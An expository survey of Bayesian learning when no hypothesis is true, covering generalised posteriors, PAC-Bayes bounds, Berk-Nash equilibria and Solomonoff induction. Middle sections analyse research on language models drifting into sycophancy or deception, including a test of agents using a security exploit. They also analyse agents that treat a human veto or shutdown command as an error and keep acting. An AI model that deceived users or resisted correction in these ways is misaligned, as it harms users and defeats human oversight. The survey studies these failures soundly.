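The last method made the posterior narrower when it should have been wider. Milder faults caused less disagreement among the methods, and with heavy-tailed noise the other three came within two percentage points of 95% coverage. The method designed for coverage had the best coverage, though Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it works in general. It must also refit the model to many resampled datasets for each candidate rate, which *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) says takes a lot of computation even in simple applications.

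All four methods need data. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that a system that must first decide which data to collect has few ways to set a learning rate.

Even the best rate may not be enough. As Jewson explains, a single number generally cannot correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Suppose an analyst estimates two means from separate instruments and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the second instrument's variance is actually 4. With a rate of 1, the 95% interval for the second mean has only 67% coverage. A rate of 1/4 corrects that interval but makes the other twice as wide as it should be.

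### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

The optimisation problem still makes sense if some other loss replaces log loss. Its solution is a Gibbs posterior:

Gibbs posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × total loss)

The hypotheses no longer have to assign probabilities to the data. They can be possible values of a median or rules for sorting email, as long as the analyst can score each one.

A suitable loss, such as Tukey's, can solve the earlier problem of the faulty sensor, whose occasional readings of 100 distorted the closest Gaussian. Tukey's loss grows with the distance between a reading and the proposed centre, up to a set limit. A reading of 100 then adds the same amount to the loss of every centre near 0, so it doesn't change their relative weights.

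Wu and Martin give a medical example in which changing the loss worked and changing the rate did not. They wanted to find the smallest improvement in a measurement, such as blood pressure, at which patients tend to feel that a treatment has helped. They first fitted a standard logistic model to data that did not follow it. With 400 patients and the most severe misspecification, nominal 95% intervals covered the true threshold between 23% and 29% of the time under all four methods of choosing the rate. Coverage had been over 70% with 100 patients, but the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong threshold. They then scored each possible threshold directly by the share of patients it misclassified. The resulting Gibbs posterior had 96% coverage when its rate was set by Syring and Martin's method, with intervals almost three times as long, but only 62% when the rate was set by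 SafeBayes.

The learning rate matters even more here because a loss has no natural scale. Changing its unit from dollars to cents multiplies every loss by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. The best hypothesis stays the same, but the posterior becomes far more concentrated.

The resulting probabilities are also harder to interpret. Bissiri and colleagues regard them as beliefs about the best hypothesis. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they consider the posterior a rule for choosing a hypothesis at random, and the prior a default for that rule. Such a rule needs more than expected utility, because maximising expected utility alone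 would put all the weight on the best hypothesis. The KL penalty spreads the weight across hypotheses.

Bayesians often compare two models by the probability each gave to the data. The corresponding number for a Gibbs posterior is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every hypothesis's loss under one model changes that model's number but not its posterior. With a learning rate of 1, adding 10 changes the number by a factor of about 22,000. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' forecasts instead.

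### A guarantee for the average error

Machine-learning theorists reached the Gibbs posterior by another route, known as PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose each hypothesis is a rule whose loss on any example is between 0 and 1, and n examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Someone fixes a prior, a positive number λ and a small probability ε before seeing them. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a bound that then holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

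expected loss on new examples ≤ average loss on the sample + λ/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/ε))/λ

Both losses are averages over rules drawn from a posterior, and KL measures how far that posterior diverges from the prior. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, including those chosen after seeing the data. According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), proofs of such bounds typically start with a guarantee for rules drawn from the prior, then extend it to every posterior by adding a penalty for moving away from the prior.

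Suppose there are 1,000 spam filters with equal prior weight and 10,000 labelled messages, and the best filter makes errors on 5% of them. Putting all the posterior weight on that filter gives a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 900, the two extra terms add up to 0.022, so with 95% confidence the filter's error rate on new messages is at most 7.2%. If 100 filters each made errors on 5% of the labelled messages, spreading the weight evenly over them would reduce the KL to 2.3 and the bound to 6.7%. With only 1,000 messages, the two terms would add about 7 percentage points to the bound for a single filter, even with the best λ for that sample size.

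For a fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior with a learning rate of λ/n, here 0.09, has the lowest bound. A filter that makes 50 more errors on the sample than another gets about one ninetieth of the other's weight.

The bound holds even if no filter is correct and the prior matches nobody's beliefs. If every filter is poor, the bound will correctly give a high error rate. It assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer applies when spammers change their tactics. Bissiri and colleagues add that minimising an error bound doesn't by itself justify treating the result as a belief.

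### Starting from a forecasting rule

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, use neither a prior nor a likelihood. They observe that someone who had seen the entire population would know its mean exactly, so uncertainty about the mean is uncertainty about the missing data. Their method simulates the missing data using any suitable rule for forecasting the next observation.

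After a coin has landed heads on all three of its tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 0.8 chance of heads. A computer simulates a toss with that probability, adds it to the record, updates the forecast and repeats. After many thousands of simulated tosses, the frequency of heads has almost settled. Repeating the whole simulation gives a different frequency each time, and the distribution of these frequencies is the martingale posterior. About 6% of them are below one half. Laplace's rule is the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior, so a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the martingale posterior is, in the limit, exactly the ordinary posterior under that prior. Fong and colleagues demonstrate the same agreement for a Gaussian mean, using ten real observations and 1,000 simulated ones in each run.

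The gain comes from forecasting rules that no prior produces. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the simulations to settle: the forecasts don't drift on average. Laplace's rule satisfies it. After three heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.8. This forecast rises to 0.833 after another head and falls to 0.667 after a tail, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, is still 0.8. A forecaster that has learned that a coin alternates doesn't satisfy the condition, because its forecast switches predictably between heads and tails.

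*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) explains that the method is "prior-free" only in the sense that nobody specifies a prior on the parameter. The assumptions are in the forecasting rule instead. For example, if a coin's first three tosses are heads and the rule forecasts from the raw frequency of heads, every simulated toss is also heads, and the posterior assigns probability 1 to the coin never landing tails. Fong and colleagues described the effect of misspecification on their method as an open question. Other researchers have since extended the method to time series and several other kinds of model.

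### Possibilities instead of probabilities

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif replace the probability of each hypothesis with a possibility between 0 and 1. The largest possibility must be 1, but the possibilities don't have to add up to 1. To update, a reasoner multiplies each prior possibility by the likelihood and divides by the largest result. If both coins in the first example start with a possibility of 1, which represents complete ignorance, three heads leave the loaded coin at 1 and reduce the fair coin to 0.24. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive this rule in two ways, one based on conserving information and the other on axioms like those of Bissiri and colleagues.

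Their analysis also shows why a reasoner cannot choose the learning rate w by maximising fit. The natural way to measure fit is to scale the likelihood to have a maximum of 1, raise it to the power w, multiply it by the prior possibility, and take the largest product. Lowering w never reduces this number, so maximising it always leads to the lowest rate allowed. They conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something" from this evidence alone.

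Possibilities don't solve the problem of a class with no true hypothesis. The best-fitting hypothesis always gets a possibility of 1, however badly it fits. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the two equally wrong coins have possibilities of 1 and about one in a million, the same ratio as under Bayes' rule.

### More data, same class

A lower learning rate delays overconfidence without preventing it. At a fixed rate of 1/4, a reasoner needs four times as much data to become as confident as it would under standard Bayes. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) use standard Bayes to fit a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve. As the number of points rises from 15 to 250, the posterior becomes increasingly certain about a line that cannot follow the curve. They conclude that generalised posteriors are no "panacea" for calibrating uncertainty,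 because they too generally narrow as data accumulate.

White and colleagues instead choose the posterior by how well its weighted mixture of models forecasts the data, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. Suppose the only models are two coins, with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and 100 tosses give 55 heads. If the method scores the mixture's forecast of each toss separately, it gives the 0.8 coin a weight of about 0.58, whereas Bayes' rule gives it a weight of almost 1. The mixture's forecast for heads is then about 0.55, close to the observed frequency. The posterior keeps weight on both coins because their mixture forecasts better than either coin alone. In a simulation of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, the method gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard inference.

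SafeBayes, by contrast, scores the hypotheses one at a time, so combining bad curves does not improve the score. Neither method helps with the alternating coin when the class contains only biased coins, because the total loss then depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, and no weighting of that loss can recover their order.

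## Acting on a wrong model

A seller sets prices based on its beliefs and sees sales only at those prices, so its beliefs affect its data. If it wrongly believes that nobody would pay more, it never raises the price and never discovers its mistake. Economists call this stable outcome a self-confirming equilibrium. The seller's beliefs match everything it observes and are wrong only about actions it doesn't take, so a few experiments with higher prices would correct them.

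If all the seller's hypotheses are false, experiments may not be enough, because the hypothesis that fits best can change with the prices the seller charges.

### A seller with the wrong demand curve

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give an example of a seller that has no costs and can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price, for a revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for a revenue of 20. The seller believes that average sales equal a − b × price, and considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these ranges.

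Suppose the seller always charges 2. The hypothesis a = 40, b = 3 fits its sales perfectly and implies that it would sell 10 units at the high price of 10, for revenue of 100. The seller therefore switches to 10, but sells only 2 units. If it kept charging 10, the best-fitting hypotheses would imply revenue of between 54 and 60 at the low price, so it would switch back to 2.

Esponda and Pouzo define a resting point for such a learner. A strategy, which may choose between actions at random, is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

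- Every action the strategy uses has the highest expected utility under that belief.
- The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the lowest average KL divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes it.

The second condition applies the earlier result about the KL-closest hypothesis to data from the agent's own actions. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the lowest divergence need not be zero, so the agent's beliefs can conflict even with the results of actions it takes all the time.

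The seller's only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, while believing that a = 40 and b = 10/3. With this belief, the seller expects revenue of 66.7 at either price. It expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price but sells only 2, and its forecast for the low price is slightly too low. One period at the high price pushes the estimate of b up as strongly as 35 periods at the low price push it down. More data never corrects the mistake, which costs the seller only about 2% of its revenue.

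Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows down which of these equilibria learning can end in. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that equilibria also exist in a class of sequential problems with no final step, a setting closer to that of an AI agent.

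Behaviour may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, call a set of actions self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from a mix of actions in the set. The rationalizable actions are those in the largest such set, and they include every action that the learner takes infinitely often. One can find them by starting with all the actions and repeatedly removing those that no such belief supports until no more can be removed, which leaves both of the seller's prices in the set.

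### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why training doesn't rid language models of some bad habits. Its first case is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. An assistant can agree with a false claim or correct it, and the user then approves or doesn't. The assistant's hypotheses differ only in θ, the probability that agreeing wins approval, and they all assume that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. None of them describes a user who usually approves of both answers, or one who rarely approves of either.

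If the assistant agrees in a share π of its answers, the best-fitting value is

θ = π × (approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − π) × (1 − approval rate for correcting)

and the assistant prefers to agree when θ is above one half. The outcome depends on the true approval rates:

| Approval for correcting | Approval for agreeing | What the assistant does in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Always corrects |
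| 0.9 | 0.7 | Keeps to either habit once it has formed |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Switches back and forth |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Always agrees |

In the second row, an assistant that always agrees wins approval 70% of the time. It infers that corrections would win approval 30% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, so it keeps agreeing. If corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time, honesty is the only possible outcome.

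An assistant that knew both rates would correct the user in the first three rows. Xu and colleagues use this assistant as their benchmark for an agent without misspecification. The comparison favors that agent, because an assistant that had to learn the two rates separately could also get stuck if it never tried correcting anyone.

Their model of hallucination has the same structure, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a truthful answer in place of correction. Their model of deception is different. It assigns a payoff of 10 to honesty, 100 to successful deception and -100 to getting caught, so deception has the higher expected payoff if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. The agent's estimate of that chance must stay within a fixed interval. If the whole interval is below 0.45, the agent keeps deceiving even if it is caught every time, because evidence can't move its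 estimate past the top of the interval. If the whole interval is above 0.45, the agent is always honest. If the interval includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium when the true risk is high, but deception remains rationalizable, since an honest agent gets no data about the risk.

### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested six models, which they count as six families, although two are Qwen models and two are GPT models. In the first test, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat. They prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by either agreeing with the user or correcting them, and gave it the results of its last ten choices. They tested a 10-by-10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 choices at each point.

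The results broadly matched the table. When only corrections usually won approval, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six models. When only agreement usually won approval, the models agreed almost all the time. Results varied widely when both responses usually won approval, and the models switched between them most often when both rarely did.

These patterns don't show that the models held the beliefs the theory attributes to them. A model that repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval would produce similar patterns without believing that the two approval rates add up to 1. A more direct test would approve a model's agreement several times, then ask it how often corrections would be approved. The theory also describes a learner that uses its whole history, while these models saw only ten past choices, so they could have switched back to an answer because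 the evidence against it had dropped out of the prompt.

In the second test, agents chose between a security exploit and an honest report, with the payoffs above, while the true risk of getting caught varied from 0 to 1. Overconfident agents used the exploit almost every time and pessimistic agents almost never did, whatever the true risk. Agents with an interval from 0.1 to 0.6 used it less as the risk rose, but still often used it when the risk was above 0.45.

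This is weaker evidence because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety its highest priority. The experiment shows that these models follow such instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that training gives them fixed beliefs like these. Neither test changed a model's weights, although the theory is meant to explain habits that models acquire in training. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference.

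### Restricting what an agent can believe

Xu and colleagues propose designing the model class as well as the reward, so that no belief available to the agent makes an unsafe action look best. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessment module that cannot output a probability below a set minimum, training on more examples of failure and caution, and removing internal circuits that represent dangerous beliefs.

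The safe floor depends on the payoffs. In the deception game, a floor of 0.5 on the estimated chance of getting caught rules out deception, because the agent deceives only when its estimate is below 0.45. If successful deception had a payoff of 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold would rise to 0.9, and an agent with the same floor could deceive again. A high floor can also make an agent refuse safe, useful actions, because no amount of data would lower its estimate below the floor. The obvious repair for the sycophancy model is to add hypotheses that let the assistant learn the two approval rates separately.

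Removing hypotheses can also make an agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that modifies itself to do better on a narrow measure may lose the ability to represent concepts such as consent or harm. Human corrections about those concepts would then look like noise to the agent.

### Learning what a person wants

Some researchers have hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would make AI systems accept correction. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent unsure of what a person wants can have a reason to let that person stop it.

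Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that its user prefers flying to rail. Booking a flight is worth 10 if the user prefers flying and −10 otherwise. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 2. Asking first is worth 6 if the user always answers correctly, and 5.5 if the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. With that error rate, the assistant does better to book without asking once it is more than 95% sure that the user prefers flying. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that deferring is never optimal if the human makes mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty.

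That is reasonable if the assistant's confidence is justified. But suppose the user prefers rail but often picks whatever is at the top of the list, and the booking site lists flights first. Of the user's last 50 choices, 30 were flights. If the assistant ignores the list order and assumes that each choice matches the user's preference 95% of the time, its odds that the user prefers flying rise to several trillion to one. A veto would divide those odds by only 19, so the assistant would treat it as a mistake.

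A related problem can arise when developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and use it to train a language model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward model seems to predict preferences well, but training on it lowers the share of outputs that people would accept. Stronger optimisation increasingly selects for features that the reward model scores too highly.

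*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a human's preferences from their orders and decides whether to follow each one. With a correct model, the ideal robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the human makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human, so less obedience is not a fault in itself.

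In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually performed as well as possible. They therefore recommend erring towards a model with more features.

One proposed check is for the robot to obey its first ten orders and test, for each order separately, whether the preferences that best explain it would lead the robot to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey. In simulations where the robot's model lacked relevant features, a robot with this check did better than one without it.

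Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the check can fail. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot chooses between an option worth 1 and another that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the bad outcome at 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human orders, and ignores a shutdown command because it calculates a higher expected value from continuing. The error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5 and makes it negative. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands,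 the human can secure an expected value of 0.9, unless the robot can bypass the shutdown button. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It ranks deference strictly above the task, so confidence about the task can't outweigh deference. The paper proves that this works for a single step, and that an agent can accept correction without being beneficial overall. An agent that failed to recognise the shutdown command, as in Carey's example of the confused actions, could still ignore it.

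### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about preferences gives an agent only a temporary reason to accept shutdown. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that its programmers know which. When they reach for the off switch, it infers that it has been pursuing the wrong one. A compromise between the other two might score 50, while the programmers could score 70 without the AI, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could score 95 by avoiding shutdown and studying the programmers until it knows the right function. If it expects to learn that much, it already has a reason to resist.

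Defenders of preference learning reply that if one of the three functions is correct and the AI can identify it, the programmers also get the outcome worth 95. They attribute the harm to a prior that leaves out the true preferences, not to the updating. Critics answer that people want an off switch in case the prior is wrong. Some defenders accept this but still see uncertainty as a useful stopgap while AI systems have much left to learn.

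*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which infers a person's goal in the game Minecraft from more than 10^400 possibilities, so a very large class of goals need not make the method unworkable. But including the true goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers cases where every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, the true goal has one best action, and the other goal is served equally well by that action or one alternative. Seeing a perfectly rational person take the shared action then raises the probability of the true goal only from 1/2 to 2/3.

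Preferences may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a different preference in every round and judges the human and the assistant by their joint regret. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an agent unsure of a person's utility function still assumes the person has one. If some human values can't be measured on a common scale, no utility function represents them correctly, so adding more utility functions to the class doesn't help.

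## Can the hypothesis class be made to contain the truth?

Most of the failures so far occurred because the class was missing a hypothesis. An obvious remedy is to include every hypothesis, or at least every one that a computer program can express. The reasoner then has to assign each hypothesis a prior weight, and equal weights are useless.

### Why learning needs a bias

Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18. It assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict what it assigns to 0. Most people would guess 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts 19¹⁶ rules that fit these three facts, about 288 quintillion. For each possible value, exactly one nineteenth of these rules assign it to 0. A Bayesian who began with equal weights on all rules has therefore learned nothing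 about the value assigned to 0, and would know nothing about the last value even after seeing the other 18.

Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Averaged over the histories, every rule is wrong half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. David Wolpert, who published the best-known of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

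Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving all histories equal weight in the average. Doing so amounts to certainty that fair coin tosses determine how the oatmeal tastes, which assumes from the start that learning is impossible. Data from such a source would also be almost impossible to compress. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound under which a program can shorten at most one in 512 strings of a given length by ten bits or more, whereas ordinary text and images compress by far more than ten bits.

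The theorems do establish that every learner must favour some possibilities before it sees any data. Experience alone can't supply this bias. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to a learner that has solved many problems and must predict what the next one will be like. If all sequences of problems are equally likely, the past ones give no information about the next.

### A prior over all programs

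In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favors sequences that short programs can produce. The programs are strings of bits that run on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Ten extra bits therefore cut a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand. The prior probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it.

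This prior gives positive weight to every probability distribution that a computer can calculate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that these include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this assumes nature is computable, an assumption that is hard to evaluate. But the earlier bound on total log loss doesn't depend on it. The prior gives any sequence at least 2^(−L) times the probability that a program of L bits gives it. Because of this property, called dominance, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor never exceeds that program's by more than L × ln 2 nats.

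Suppose a 200-bit program prints the alternating sequence of heads and tails. Solomonoff's predictor then loses at most 139 nats, however long the sequence runs, while the mixture of a fair and a loaded coin lost almost 694 nats in the first 1,000 tosses. If the predictor always guesses the more likely outcome, then each time it is wrong, it gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half and so lost at least ln 2 nats. It can therefore guess wrong at most 200 times. The coin with doubling runs needs a somewhat longer program, but the same argument applies.

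However, no computer can calculate these probabilities, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed the sequence. This total rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is. A forecast of the next toss is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they grow. Mathematicians call a quantity limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even if no one can tell when the guesses have become accurate.

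### Putnam's diagonal argument

A cleverer predictor might be both computable and able to learn every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that none can be. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which builds a sequence to defeat any given computable predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next toss is heads.
2. If the answer is one half or less, make the toss heads. Otherwise, make it tails.
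3. Show the predictor the result and repeat.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never assigns the actual outcome a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 0.69 nats on every toss.

Laplace's rule, for example, starts with a forecast of 1/2 for heads, so the first toss is heads. The forecast rises to 2/3, so the second is tails. It returns to 1/2, which gives heads, then rises to 3/5, which gives tails. The result is the alternating coin. A reasoner could add alternation to its class, but another sequence would defeat the enlarged predictor. Every computable Bayesian reasoner therefore leaves out some computable hypothesis.

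Solomonoff's predictor avoids Putnam's argument only because it is incomputable. Anyone using it would have to approximate it, and stop at some point to make a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Defenders treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that real systems approach as they get more computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg considers it empty to call a system an approximation in this sense, because for any computable method one can choose a universal machine and a computation limit that make it count as one. The approximation also lacks the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

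Putnam's argument can matter in practice when a predictor faces an opponent that can run a copy of it, because the opponent can follow Putnam's steps exactly and choose outcomes that make its predictions fail. Natural processes seldom work against a predictor in this way.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on log loss by only a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For any record of 10,000 tosses, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. The choice of machine can therefore determine the forecasts on any fixed amount of data.

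For an agent that acts, the choice of universal Turing machine used to define the prior can have a permanent effect. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The paper defines an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but sends it to "hell", where it never receives reward again, if it deviates.

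Suppose future reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the prior gives this environment 99% of the weight and the usual mixture 1%. Deviating from the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the 99% weight never changes. The agent still learns to predict the results of its own actions well. In a task that rewards correct guesses of a bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

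The machine that causes this problem doesn't have to be very strange. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on it. A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it sees the same data whatever it forecasts, but AIXI, like the seller who never raises the price, chooses actions that prevent it from seeing the data that would correct its prior.

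Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is admissible, or Pareto optimal, over the class of computable environments. For any policy and any given rival, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival. Admissibility, already a weak requirement, therefore can't help choose between policies here.

One response is to look for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the prior is relative and tie it to what the reasoner can already access. For someone with an internet connection, for example, a one-line download command is a short program for the text of *Hamlet*. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting one only to the extent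 that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. This gives a principled reason to prefer one machine over another for prediction, but the theorem doesn't cover the choice of actions, and the predictor is still incomputable.

A defender might also say that reasoners with different machines will agree in the long run, and that computable approximations make up for the ideal's incomputability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

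Extra exploration can free an agent from a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In the example above, the agent would sometimes draw an ordinary environment and break the rule, but if hell were real, breaking the rule would send it there. Leike and Hutter warn that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

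### Certain of its own success

Even if a prior rules nothing out, the reasoner may be too confident that it will find the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride) considers a reasoner that sees an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Its prior puts half the weight on a fair coin and spreads the rest over all periodic sequences, so no finite amount of data settles the question conclusively.

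Someone can confuse this reasoner forever. They show it a repeating pattern until it thinks the sequence is probably periodic, then irregular bits until it thinks otherwise. Next they repeat the entire sequence so far until it again thinks the sequence is probably periodic, and so on. Belot proves that sequences like this are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending the sequence by as many bits as they like, a player who wants to confuse the reasoner can succeed whatever the other does. Yet the reasoner assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

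Belot acknowledges that other methods of judging periodicity fail on similar sequences. The complaint is that a Bayesian cannot admit any chance of failing in the long run. Similarly, a Bayesian who gives a probability of snow each day must be certain that these probabilities will eventually match the frequencies, even though Putnam's trick of always choosing the outcome the forecaster considers less likely would prevent it.

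*Bayesian Humility* replies that this certainty depends on countable additivity, an axiom about infinite lists of mutually exclusive possibilities. It requires the probability that one of them is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject the axiom, as de Finetti did, can doubt their own eventual success.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues instead argue against the topological standard, because a reasoner who adopted it would need extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. By that standard, the frequency of heads never settles in a typical sequence, so the coin with doubling runs would be more typical than a fair one. They propose that a modest reasoner is one who lets new evidence resolve disagreements.

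This is a good reason not to treat Belot's sequences as likely in nature. But it doesn't give a reasoner who keeps countable additivity any way to express doubt about its own convergence, and an AI system may face people who choose its data to mislead it.

### Opponents that reason back

A universal prior over computable environments also leaves out the agent that uses it. AIXI, which uses such a prior, is incomputable, so if two copies meet, each faces an environment outside its hypothesis class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which can't be true of both copies.

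In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game, each choosing the best strategy given its beliefs about the others. They proved that if every player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also named the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

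Small classes with this property exist. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the class contains only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, plus one that never defects first but defects forever once the opponent does. If a player is sure that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its best response is also in the class. It cooperates until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defects. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

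In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Anne wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each player's program chooses its move by running the other's. Anne's program runs Ben's, which runs Anne's, and so on, so neither ever moves. If Ben's program stops early and plays a predictable move, Anne can match it. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to play heads or tails with equal probability, but a player who maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise unless it is exactly indifferent between the moves.

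John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games like this one, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
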